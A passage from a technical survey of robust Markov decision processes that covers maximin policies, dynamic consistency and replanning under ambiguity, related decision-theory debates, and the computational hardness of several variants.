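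Sometimes the agent only has to count steps. Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = 1/2 in which the agent can leave its starting state once. In model 1, action a₁ takes it out with a total return of 1 from that point on, and action a₂ leaves it where it is with no reward. In model 2, a₂ takes it out with a total return of 4, and a₁ leaves it where it is. A stationary policy that takes a₁ with probability x returns

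2x/(1 + x) in model 1 and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in model 2.

The first expression rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at x ≈ 0.869, where both are about 0.93. The policy "a₁ first, then a₂" returns 1 in model 1 and 2 in model 2, so it guarantees 1. No policy can guarantee more, because 1 is the highest possible return in model 1.

The second policy works because an agent that is still in the starting state after taking a₁ must be in model 2. A stationary policy cannot use this fact, since it must choose actions with the same probabilities on both visits. The same policy now has a different occupancy measure in each model, so a stationary policy that matches a history-dependent one in model 1 may fail to match it in model 2.

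Adding averages of the two models removes the benefit of memory here too. If each action's chance of taking the agent out can be anything between the two models' values, with the two chances still adding up to 1, no policy guarantees more than about 0.93. Memory no longer helps because the enlarged set is convex and, since the uncertainty affects only one state, s-rectangular.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work out when memory helps for s-rectangular transition sets in general. Memory never raises the guarantee if the set is convex and the agent can randomize. If the set is not convex, memory can help, but only against an adversary who has to keep the same transitions throughout, because the agent has nothing to learn about one who can change them at every step. They conclude that the usual dynamic-programming recursion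 fails when the agent can learn about a fixed adversary by experimenting.

For that case they propose a policy that explores for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts as if the estimates were exact. If the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time D, the policy's shortfall per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1, though perhaps very slowly. By their formula, a problem with 3 states, 2 actions and D = 2 needs 1,536 steps of exploration for each time the policy plans to try every action in every state. The exploration phase is long enough for even one such round only when 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, exceeds two million.

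### Learning over an unlimited run

If only the long-run average reward matters, the reward lost during any finite period of learning does not affect the result. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, use this to solve a problem where the transition probabilities are uncertain and coupled across states, so the usual recursion does not work. The adversary picks one transition model at the start and keeps it, and the agent may use its whole history.

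Wang and Si measure an agent's regret after T steps as T times the best long-run average reward for the true model, minus the reward the agent has collected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep this regret sublinear, meaning that regret divided by T goes to zero. Wang and Si prove that any policy with sublinear expected regret under every candidate model is a maximin policy. Such a policy's long-run average equals the best possible average under each candidate, as if the agent had known the true model in advance. Its worst case is therefore the lowest of those best averages, and no policy can do better than that under the least favourable candidate.

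The result is empty if the agent can make a mistake it cannot undo. In Wang and Si's counterexample, the agent's first action takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to one that gives 0 forever, and which action leads to which state depends on the candidate. Every policy therefore receives at least 1/2 less per step than the optimum under at least one candidate. To rule this out, Wang and Si assume that the candidates are weakly communicating. Under each one, there is a group of states within which the agent can get from any state to any other, and it eventually leaves the remaining states for good. Suitable learning algorithms exist under this assumption, and the same algorithm is optimal for every candidate set that satisfies it. This generality is convenient, but it shows that the average-reward criterion requires little of a policy.

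An agent can have an optimal long-run average reward without performing well early on. Suppose there is no uncertainty, and one action gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. An agent that takes the worse action whenever the step number is a perfect square still has an optimal long-run average of 1. But it has lost 1,000 in total reward by step one million, and its losses grow without limit. Learning algorithms have a similar problem because they have to keep exploring. Their losses over T steps typically grow in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

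Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this under the worst-case model. It runs in stages, each twice as long as the one before. The agent begins each stage by following the best stationary policy for that model while statistically testing whether the observed transitions fit the model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. The probability of a false alarm shrinks faster than the stages grow, so the total expected loss of reward from false alarms is finite. With rewards between 0 and 1 and one choice of settings, the agent's expected total reward is at most 8/7 times a constant, plus 1/3, below what it would get by receiving the maximin average at every step. The constant measures how much the starting state can matter under the worst-case model.

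This bound requires a unique worst-case model that the agent knows. It also requires either that the test can distinguish every other candidate from the worst-case model or that the stationary policy keeps visiting every state under that model. In the second case, the test can miss a candidate that differs only in actions the policy never takes, but the policy then earns the same as under the worst-case model, so the bound still holds. Wang and Si say that a more complicated policy could keep the losses bounded without either condition, though probably not with so simple a bound. Under a candidate that the test can detect, the agent's total eventually exceeds the maximin benchmark by a growing margin, but the theorem doesn't limit how far behind the agent may fall first. The delay could be longest for candidates that closely resemble the worst-case model, because the test then needs more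 data to reject the worst-case model.

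## Why replanning with the same criterion changes the plan

In the running example, the maximin policy takes action a with probability 3/4 in state A and guarantees a return of 1.625. Suppose the coin sends the agent to A, and it solves the maximin problem again from there. If it takes a with probability q, its expected reward is 1 − q under candidate 1 and 1 + 3q under candidate 2. The first is never larger than the second, so the worst case is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. The agent therefore abandons its original plan, which would guarantee only 0.25 from A, and takes b, which guarantees 1.

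An agent that replans like this always takes b in A. Measured from the start, that policy returns 2 under candidate 1 and 0.5 under candidate 2, so the guarantee falls from 1.625 to 0.5. The agent used the same criterion both times and learned nothing about the reward function in between.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it is still willing to carry out its plan when it reaches a situation the plan provided for. More exactly, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, require the chosen plan to remain optimal after the news arrives, among feasible plans with the same consequences as the chosen plan in every situation the news has ruled out. An agent with one known reward function always meets this condition, but a maximin agent may not.

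### What the fresh calculation leaves out

From the start, a policy that takes a with probability p returns

½ × 3 + ½(1 − p) under candidate 1 and ½ × 0 + ½(1 + 3p) under candidate 2.

State B contributes 1.5 under candidate 1 and nothing under candidate 2. This offsets the effect of choosing a, which earns nothing under candidate 1 but 4 under candidate 2. When the agent recalculates in A, it leaves out B's contribution. Candidate 1 is then the worst case whatever the agent does, and choosing a lowers the reward under candidate 1.

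Rewards earlier in the run can have the same effect. Suppose there is no coin, the agent passes through B on its way to A, and discounting is negligible. Before setting out, the agent compares 3 + (1 − q) with 1 + 3q and chooses q = 3/4. After leaving B, it recalculates without the 3 and favours b.

Whether the change of plan is a mistake depends partly on whether the agent will face the same problem again. If it faces the coin example 1,000 times under the same unknown candidate, it will land in B about half the time, and under candidate 1 it will collect B's reward each time it does. Keeping to the mixture guarantees an expected total of 1,625, while replanning in every run guarantees only 500. In a single run, however, an agent in A knows that it will never receive B's reward, so it is less clear why that reward should still affect its choice.

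### No policy is best from every start

Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every starting distribution. He compares this to subgame perfect equilibrium in game theory, which requires players to play well even in parts of the game they never reach. With a known reward function, a uniformly optimal policy always exists, and an agent that follows it has no reason to change course when it replans. The running example has no such policy, because the best policy from A always takes b, but the best policy from the coin toss usually takes a.

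Replanning with the same criterion can change the plan even when the candidate set is convex, as his own example shows. The example has two states and γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. The rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1.

| State | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 − t | −1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 2t − 1 |

Let y be the probability of taking a₁ in s₁. If the agent starts in s₁, its return is (1 − y)(2t − 1). This is lowest at t = 0, where it equals y − 1, so the agent should always take a₁, which guarantees a return of 0.

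Now suppose the agent starts in either state with probability 1/2. In s₀ it should always take a₁, since 1 − t is never below 0. Its return is then

½[(1 − t) + (1 − y)(2t − 1)],

which is linear in t, so the minimum is at one of the ends. The return is y/2 at t = 0 and (1 − y)/2 at t = 1. The best choice is therefore y = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4. With y = 1, the best policy from s₁, the agent would guarantee only 0.

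A low t makes a₂ a bad choice in s₁ but raises the reward in s₀. If the agent might start in s₀, this higher reward partly offsets the loss from taking a₂ in s₁ when t is low. The agent can therefore take a₂ half the time in s₁ to protect against a high t.

### Why Bellman's principle fails

Bellman's principle is that an optimal plan is still optimal from any state it reaches. It lets a planner work backwards from the end of the problem and summarize everything that follows a state in one number. The principle holds for a known reward function because the expected return is an average over the states the agent may reach, so improving the return from any of them improves the total.

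The minimum over candidates breaks this link. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent lands in state s, and let Vₛ(π, r) be its return from there. For any policy,

min over r of Σₛ p(s) Vₛ(π, r) ≥ Σₛ p(s) min over r of Vₛ(π, r).

The left side uses one reward function throughout, while the right side can use a different one for each state. In the running example, the maximin policy has 13/8 on the left and 1/8 on the right. For the policy that always takes b, both sides are 1/2. A planner that works backwards compares the right sides and picks the wrong policy. The two sides are equal if the set of reward functions is s-rectangular, because the worst rewards for all the states can then occur together.

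No other single number would work as a summary of A. The maximin policy's returns from A, (1/4, 13/4), are better than b's (1, 1) when combined with B's (3, 0), but worse on their own. A planner working backwards would therefore have to keep every pair of returns that could turn out to be best.

Wang and colleagues check the usual recursion for 36 combinations of agent and adversary in problems with uncertain transitions. They consider only rectangular sets because they do not expect the recursion to hold for coupled sets in general. Even with rectangular sets, the recursion fails for five of the combinations, and these failures are tied to learning about the adversary. In the running example, the agent has nothing to learn, but the recursion still fails because the states are coupled.

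### Ways to deal with the conflict

| Approach | Choice in A | Guarantee from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the first plan | a with probability 3/4 | 1.625 |
| Enlarge the set until it is rectangular | b | 0.5 |
| Keep the original weights and tie-breaking probabilities | a with probability 3/4 | 1.625 |
| Carry forward the payoffs of other branches | a with probability 3/4 | 1.625 |
| Anticipate later choices | b | 0.5, unless the agent can bind itself |

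The simplest approach is to solve the linear program once, store the policy and never recalculate. The agent then loses the main benefit of replanning, the ability to respond when its model turns out to be wrong. The policy also depends heavily on where the model starts. If the designers had started it with the agent already in A, the plan would have been to take b, and the maximin criterion does not determine how far back the model should start.

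Enlarging the set makes the agent consistent because it then chooses b from the start. The agent accepts a guarantee that is 1.125 lower to protect itself against a combination of rewards that the original set excluded.

If the agent keeps the worst-case weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with one mixed reward function, so Bellman's principle applies again. Landing in A is no reason to change the weights, because the coin has the same odds under both candidates. But a and b tie under the mixed rewards, so the agent also has to remember to take a with probability 3/4. If a real opponent has already drawn a candidate with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, this is ordinary equilibrium reasoning, since the agent cannot gain by departing from the mixture. Without an opponent, it is harder to justify mixing in exactly these proportions when both actions look equally good.

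Carrying payoffs forward gives it a reason. Suppose the plan brings the agent to its present situation at step t with probability ρ. Let Cₖ be the expected discounted reward under candidate k from everything except what happens from this point on. It includes rewards already earned and rewards on branches that chance did not take. The agent then chooses how to continue by maximizing

min over k of [ Cₖ + γᵗρ × (return from here under rₖ) ].

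In A, the carried payoffs are C₁ = 1.5 and C₂ = 0, and ρ = 1/2. The agent therefore maximizes the lower of

1.5 + ½(1 − q) and ½(1 + 3q).

Both equal 1.625 at q = 3/4, and any other q gives a lower minimum. The method works in general because the expression is the original objective with the rest of the plan held fixed. If another continuation did better, the original plan would not have been optimal.

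The drawback is that the agent has to store K extra numbers, which depend on what it would have done elsewhere. It also has to stick to the plan when another action ties with the planned one. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, each with a safe and a risky action. Candidate 1 always gives 1, and candidate 2 gives 2 for a safe action and 0 for a risky one. The plan is to take the safe action in both states, which guarantees 1. In either state, the agent calculates that switching to the risky action would still guarantee 1, because the expected return under candidate 2 would only fall from 2 to 1. But if it switches in both states, the expected return under candidate 2 is 0, and so is the guarantee.

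The update rule in infra-Bayesianism also carries payoffs forward. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this theory for agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions and who rank policies by their lowest expected utility. Each member of the set has a scale and an offset. After an event, the rule multiplies the scale by the probability the member assigned to the event, and increases the offset by the expected utility from the cases in which the event does not happen. A final normalization adjusts all members in the same way, so it does not affect the agent's choice.

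If the two candidates start with scale 1 and offset 0, then on arrival in A both scales become 1/2 and the offsets become 1.5 and 0. The agent again maximizes the lower of the two expressions above. If the candidates also differed in their transition probabilities, the scales would differ too, and future rewards would count for less under a candidate that had assigned the observed event a low probability.

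An agent can also accept that it will change its mind and plan accordingly. In the running example, it can foresee that it will take b in A, so its guarantee is 0.5. Before the coin lands, it would give up as much as 1.125 in reward for a device that binds it to the 3/4 mixture. It would give up the same amount to fix its action before learning which state it is in, even though that information is free.

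Failing to anticipate the change can be worse. Suppose b is always available, but the agent must give up 0.1 reward in advance to keep a available. An agent that expects to follow its plan will give up the 0.1, because a guarantee of 1.525 is better than 0.5. If it then reaches A and takes b, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had refused, whichever candidate is correct and however the coin lands.

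### The same conflict in decision theory

Economists usually study a version in which the payoffs are known and the probabilities are uncertain. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 model, a person has a set of probability distributions and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the set. In the standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red. If both bets also pay out on yellow, many of the same people prefer the bet on red. In each case they choose the bet with known odds, which are 1/3 for black alone and 2/3 for red or yellow.

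Suppose they learn whether the ball is yellow before they choose between black and red. If it is yellow, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, they face the same choice whether or not yellow would have paid, so a person who considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both cases. This contradicts one of the original preferences. The payoff on yellow plays the same role as state B.

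Hanany and Klibanoff give an example in which the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. If both bets also pay on yellow, the bet on red guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and the bet on black only 7/12. When the person learns that the ball is not yellow, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution puts the probability of black between 4/9 and 4/7. The bet on black now guarantees a 4/9 chance and the bet on red only 3/7, so the person switches to black.

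In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) assume that preferences depend only on what can still happen. Under their axioms, a person is dynamically consistent, and so avoids such reversals, exactly when the set of distributions is rectangular and the person updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with other members' probabilities for what follows it.

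Every set has a smallest rectangular set that contains it, but using the larger set can reverse the original preference. In Hanany and Klibanoff's case, the enlargement lowers the guarantee for red from 2/3 to 4/7 and leaves the guarantee for black at 7/12, so the person prefers black both before and after the news. Epstein and Schneider find a similar reversal in their own version of the urn and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

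They argue that rectangularity is natural in much of finance and macroeconomics, where people tend to describe uncertainty one step at a time. In one of their examples, a random walk's probability of moving up can lie anywhere in an interval at every step, regardless of the past. A set of distributions built this way is rectangular. They also distinguish the distributions a person considers possible from the set used to evaluate plans, which may be larger because it incorporates backward reasoning.

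*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) describes the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular. In the running example, the new expert would believe that B and a both pay nothing, although each original expert thinks one of them pays well. Which experts a person needs to add also depends on what the person will learn. If people learned whether the ball was black, rather than whether it was yellow, the original set for Ellsberg's urn would already be rectangular.

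Hanany and Klibanoff instead keep the original preferences and let the update depend on the plan. If both bets pay on yellow, the plan is to bet on red, so they keep only distributions that make red at least as likely as black. If yellow pays nothing, the plan is to bet on black, so they keep only those that make black at least as likely as red. If a suitable hedge is also available, the two updated sets have no distribution in common, even though the urn and the news are the same. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for such updates.

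After this kind of update, the agent may be willing to follow its plan but not strictly prefer it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule for updating the set of distributions can always preserve a strict preference for the original plan. The running example shows why, if we treat the weights on the candidates as probabilities. In A, the largest updated set their rule allows contains every weight on candidate 1 from 0 to 3/4. Each policy then guarantees exactly 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 3/4 mixture. No other set of weights helps, because the guarantee in A is always linear in q, so 3/4 can never be the unique optimum. With carried payoffs, 3/4 is the unique optimum.

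### Objections and replies

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to all of these approaches. They argue that Ellsberg's preferences look reasonable only until people have to act on them over time. In their example about sunk costs, a winning bet pays 10, and the probability of red can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Before learning whether the ball is yellow, a person can pay a fee to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. If the fee is below 10/3, someone who sticks to the best plan pays it and later bets on red. If it is higher, they keep their money and bet on black. Once they know that the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person should be embarrassed to choose differently in them.

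The person bets on red because the fee bought a payoff on yellow. The fee itself doesn't change the bet, since it is the same whatever colour the ball is. The objection is therefore to carrying forward the payoff of a branch that can no longer happen, as an agent does when it allows for B after landing in A. The objection is weaker against carrying forward rewards already earned. An agent that has passed through B has 3 more under candidate 1, which matters to anyone who cares about the total.

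Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that plan-dependent updating is circular, because the plan determines the beliefs that are supposed to justify it. In their view, the rule amounts to advice to make a plan and stick to it. The rule can also take more computation to apply, because a plan-dependent agent has to solve the whole problem in advance, while a Bayesian can wait to see what happens and then work out what to do in that case only.

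They accuse Epstein and Schneider of ignoring the situations in which news would cause a reversal. They also find it absurd that people who anticipate their reversals would pay to avoid information. A smoker throws away cigarettes because reasoning can't remove the craving, but someone who dislikes the consequences of a decision model can change the model.

One proposed explanation for Ellsberg's preferences is that caution is sensible in real life, where the person offering a bet can often influence the odds, and people may carry this caution over to experiments in which nobody can tamper with the urn. This reasoning would justify maximin for a robot whose opponent hides sensors, but not for an agent that is merely unsure what its user wants.

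In his reply, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, says that some such trade-off is unavoidable. A theory of choice under uncertain probabilities can have any two of three features:

- It allows every attitude to such uncertainty, including Ellsberg's preferences.
- Choices depend only on what can still happen.
- People carry out their plans.

Epstein and Schneider restrict which ambiguity-averse preferences are allowed, Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi regards the choice among these options as a matter of taste, not a test of rationality.

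Siniscalchi also denies that his agents dislike information. If they could commit to a plan for each piece of news, information could never hurt them, because they would be free to ignore it. They sometimes refuse it because they know that, after hearing it, they would choose differently from how they now plan to. In such cases, they value the ability to commit more than the information. He agrees with his critics that failing to anticipate one's own reversals is irrational, and he shares some of their doubts about letting past branches affect present choices.

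The choice seems easier for someone designing an agent to meet a guarantee than for a person deciding how to act. The designer chooses before the run and wants the highest worst-case return from that point, so in the running example any design that takes b in A fails. A designer who expects to judge the agent by its prospects from A onwards has a different objective, and the original calculation was the wrong one for it.

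Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, disputes that there is a conflict, arguing that standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better formalization removes the tension. People do seem to change their plans, however. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked subjects to choose before and after a signal in a variation of Ellsberg's experiment. Most of those who avoided unknown odds violated at least one of the two principles. They were more likely to base their choices only on what could still happen than to keep to their plans.

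### Wanting to draw again

A maximin agent's own random draws can also make it want to change its plan. Suppose the agent carries forward the payoffs from B, reaches A and draws an action from the 3/4 mixture. Measured from the start, taking a for certain guarantees 1.5, taking b for certain guarantees 0.5, and drawing again guarantees 1.625. So whichever action it drew, the agent would rather draw again than take it. The same is true after every draw, so an agent that can redraw without penalty may never act. Zollman's traveller, who wanted to toss her coin again after seeing the result, had the same problem.

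The agent can avoid this by treating its own draw as another chance event and carrying forward the payoffs of the action it did not draw. Suppose it draws b, which happens with probability 1/4 once it is in A. Under candidate 1, B contributes 1.5 and the undrawn a contributes nothing. Under candidate 2, B contributes nothing and the undrawn a contributes ½ × ¾ × 4 = 1.5. If the agent now takes a with probability q after all, its returns are

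1.5 + (1 − q)/8 under candidate 1 and 1.5 + (1 + 3q)/8 under candidate 2.

The lower of these is highest at q = 0, so the agent keeps b. A similar calculation shows that it keeps a if it draws a.

Other authors do not expect agents to keep track of draws in this way. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade 2022) assumes that agents do not update their preferences when they learn the result of an independent random draw, but allows no other kind of dynamic inconsistency. In an earlier version, Bade (2016) explains that such agents carry out optimal plans without randomization, but not every optimal plan with it. If they carried out every optimal plan, their behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of Bayesians.

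Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) show that dynamic consistency makes people indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty is resolved, although they may still strictly prefer some randomizations after it is resolved. In the running example, an agent that judged each draw only by the guarantee it led to would take a, as it would against an adversary who sees the draw. An agent meant to use the 3/4 mixture therefore has to remember the action it did not draw, or act on each draw immediately without recalculating.

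## Which versions of the problem are computationally hard

If the agent knows the transitions and may randomize, a linear program can find a maximin policy for a polytope of reward functions in polynomial time, even when the reward uncertainty is coupled between states. The problem becomes hard if the policy must be deterministic, if the transitions are also uncertain, or if the goal is to minimize regret over the polytope.

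A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The usual way to prove NP-hardness is a reduction, which rewrites instances of a problem already known to be NP-hard as instances of the new one. NP-hardness only concerns the worst instances, and many practical ones are much easier.

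### Deviation budgets

A coupled reward set with trillions of candidates can still be easy to handle. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets the parameters of at most D states deviate from a nominal model, each within its own set, because many independent errors seldom happen together. If each of 1,000 states deviates independently with probability 0.01, the paper's bound implies that at most 18 deviate, with probability at least 95%, whereas a rectangular set would allow all 1,000 to deviate at once.

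They prove that if only rewards can deviate, and each state's own set is easy to optimize over, a planner who may randomize can find a maximin policy in polynomial time. The reason is easiest to see when the agent gets its reward at the end of the run, in a terminal state. Let the reward in terminal state t drop from r(t) to r′(t) if it deviates. If the agent ends in t with probability μ(t), a drop there costs it

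ℓ(t) = μ(t) (r(t) − r′(t)).

The adversary just picks the D largest costs. Their sum equals the minimum over q ≥ 0 of Dq + Σₜ max{ℓ(t) − q, 0}, and the D-th largest cost is a value of q that gives this minimum. The planner can therefore solve

maximize Σₜ μ(t) r(t) − Dq − Σₜ z(t)
subject to

- z(t) ≥ ℓ(t) − q, for every terminal state t
- the flow constraints on μ
- μ, z and q ≥ 0.

With 100 terminal states and D = 10, the adversary has more than 17 trillion ways to use its whole budget, but the program needs only 101 extra variables.

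### Deterministic policies

Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke prove that finding the best deterministic policy for the same kind of problem is NP-hard, even if the run has only two steps and only one terminal reward may deviate.

The reduction starts from 3-Partition, the problem of deciding whether 3n whole numbers that add up to nB can be divided into n groups that each add up to B. The corresponding planning problem has a start state, one middle state for each number, and n terminal states. From the start, the agent moves to the middle state for the number b with probability b/(nB). It then chooses a terminal state and moves there with certainty. Every terminal state gives a reward of 1, except that the adversary can reduce one of these rewards to 0.

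A deterministic policy sends each middle state to one terminal state, so it divides the numbers into n groups. The adversary cancels the reward in the terminal state that the agent reaches most often, which leaves a return of

1 − (the highest probability of any terminal state).

The n probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/n. It equals 1/n only if all the groups have the same sum. A deterministic policy with a worst-case return of 1 − 1/n therefore exists exactly when the numbers can be divided into n groups with equal sums.

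For example, take n = 2 and the numbers 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5, which add up to 20. The most even split is 11 and 9, so the best deterministic policy guarantees 9/20, or 0.45. An agent that may randomize doesn't need to split the numbers, because it can guarantee 0.5 by choosing a terminal state with a fair coin wherever it is.

Wu and colleagues call the planning problem strongly NP-hard because, like 3-Partition, it stays hard when the numbers are small. If large numbers are allowed, two candidate reward functions are enough to make it NP-hard. With two terminal states and any number of middle states, solving the planning problem requires deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums, which is another standard NP-hard problem.

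Wu and colleagues show that, with more steps and a larger budget, even finding a nearly optimal deterministic policy is hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best deterministic return unless P = NP, which would mean that all these hard problems have fast algorithms.

The proof uses a network with several sources, each with its own destination. It is computationally hard to decide whether paths can join every source to its destination without any two sharing a point. A deterministic policy chooses one exit from each point, so two routes that meet can never separate again. The agent starts at source i with probability proportional to εⁱ, for some small ε, and destination i gives a reward inversely proportional to εⁱ. The rewards are scaled so that each destination contributes exactly 1 to the return if its own source leads to it. The adversary can cancel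 all but one of the rewards, so the worst-case return is the smallest contribution. Some policy guarantees a return of 1 if separate paths exist; otherwise, no policy guarantees more than ε. An algorithm that always achieved a fixed fraction of the optimum could therefore decide whether separate paths exist, provided ε was below that fraction.

For the two-step problem with one deviation, Wu and colleagues give an approximation algorithm that guarantees almost a fifth of the best deterministic return. It computes two policies and keeps the better one. The first works well when the optimal policy would lose a lot to the adversary. To find it, the algorithm tries each terminal state in turn, requires a certain amount of reward there, and collects as much as it can elsewhere. The agent then keeps at least one of the two amounts, whichever reward the adversary cancels. The second policy is for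 cases where the optimal policy would lose little, and it limits how much reward can depend on any one terminal state.

A planner with a short list of candidate reward functions can add a binary variable x(s, a) to the linear program for each action in each state. The constraints μ(s, a) ≤ x(s, a)/(1 − γ) and Σₐ x(s, a) = 1 allow only one action per state. Mixed-integer solvers can often solve moderately sized problems of this kind, but their running time can grow exponentially.

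### Uncertain transitions

For a stationary policy π, let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states and r_π the vector of expected rewards. The return is

p₀ᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π.

This is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, which appear inside a matrix inverse.

In a small example, an agent must get through two doors to earn a reward of 1. The first opens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and the agent knows only that p lies between 0 and 1. Its chance of success is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so the adversary's problem has two separate minima. With many such parameters, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. If each door had its own independent interval, the adversary would choose the lowest probability for both.

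Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard when a general polytope describes the transitions. He adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a network of points with one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

Each point in the network becomes a state with a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide. The run starts in a state s₀, which gives a reward of 1 at every visit, and the other states give no reward. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities, but transitions can only follow the network's links. The probabilities of entering each state must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of leaving it. These constraints are all linear.

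The adversary wants to keep the agent away from s₀ for as long as possible. The constraint on arrivals forces the agent to return within n steps on average. Discounting is convex in time, so for a given average, the adversary does best to make every return take equally long. The agent's return is therefore at least

1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ).

The adversary can lower it to this value only if the agent always takes exactly n steps to come back, which is possible exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast algorithm for computing the worst case could therefore also determine whether the cycle exists.

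The problem remains hard with a deviation budget if the adversary fixes its choices in advance. Mannor and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even if each state's parameters vary only along a line segment, whether or not the agent can randomize or use its history. For deterministic policies, Wu and colleagues show that with a budget of two deviations, it is NP-hard to tell whether any policy guarantees more than zero. With a larger budget, the problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard. This class covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?", where checking a proposed choice can itself be hard. Under standard assumptions, no mixed-integer program of polynomial size can express such a problem.

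### When the adversary adapts

The budget problem becomes easy again if the adversary is stronger. In the adaptive model of Mannor and colleagues, the adversary sees the current state and the agent's action at each step before deciding whether to use a deviation. The agent sees each deviation after it happens, so both sides know how many are left. If an action may lead to either of two states, a non-adaptive adversary with one deviation has to choose beforehand which state to use it on, while an adaptive one can wait and use it on the state the agent reaches.

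The planner can now work backwards. Let v(s, d) be the value of being in state s with d deviations left. For each action, the adversary compares two options: keep the nominal parameters and leave d unchanged, or choose the worst parameters for this state and reduce d by 1. The agent picks the action for which the lower of the two values is highest. The planner needs to store only D + 1 values for each state and time step.

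Mannor and colleagues tested this on a shop that orders stock daily for 100 days. The shop usually gets about 10 customers a day, but 20 on occasional rush days. They simulated 100,000 runs for each setting. When the budget was close to the expected number of rush days, the policy earned about as much as one computed with the true probability of a rush. Policies that allowed for no rush days, or for a rush every day, did worse.

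Grand-Clément objects that this model requires the agent to know which probabilities the adversary used, when it would normally see only the next state. Mannor and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when a deviation comes with a visible signal, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or produces outcomes that would be very unlikely under the nominal model.

The method applies not only to budgets. Grand-Clément explains that it works in a finite-horizon problem if the adversary's past choices always leave one of at most k different sets of possible future transitions, because the planner can then add the current set to the state. Uncertainty sets that meet this condition are called k-rectangular. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of D deviations gives k = D + 1.

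### Rectangular and nearly rectangular transition sets

Rectangularity avoids the conflict between states that makes the general problem hard. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem build the transition set from observed data so that it contains the true probabilities at a chosen confidence level. They then find a policy by solving convex programs of moderate size.

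It is not fully settled how hard the rectangular problems are to solve exactly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies whether some policy guarantees a given return when the sets are polytopes described by inequalities. For sa-rectangular sets, a linear program evaluates a fixed policy in polynomial time, so the question is in NP. If the discount factor is fixed, policy iteration also finds an optimal policy in polynomial time.

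The difficulty comes from discount factors very close to 1. Pérez shows that a polynomial-time algorithm that takes the discount factor as part of its input would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Parity games are two-player games on graphs, and whether they can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. For s-rectangular sets, where the optimal value can be irrational, Pérez proves only that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

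Some coupled transition sets are no harder than rectangular ones. Suppose every row of transition probabilities is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors, which can vary independently of each other. Two states that use the same factor are coupled. But if rewards don't depend on the next state, the same choice of that factor is worst for both. The adversary makes each factor favour next states with low values, and these are the same wherever the agent is coming from. Grand-Clément proves that each stationary policy has the same worst-case return over this set as over its sa-rectangular enlargement.

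The argument fails if rewards depend on the next state, because a next state that is bad to reach from one state may be good to reach from another. Evaluating a single policy is then NP-hard even with one factor. According to Grand-Clément, the tractability claimed in the original papers on such sets holds only if rewards don't depend on the next state.

For other coupled sets, a planner can bound a policy's guarantee, meaning its worst-case return, without solving the hard problem. Planning for the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled one gives a policy and a return that the policy is certain to achieve, although its true guarantee may be much higher. The policy's return under any transition model in the coupled set is an upper bound on its guarantee, and the planner can use local search to look for a model that makes this bound low. If the two bounds are close, the planner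 knows the guarantee almost exactly, but the policy may not be nearly optimal, since a policy chosen for the larger set may be too cautious.

### Rewards and transitions uncertain together

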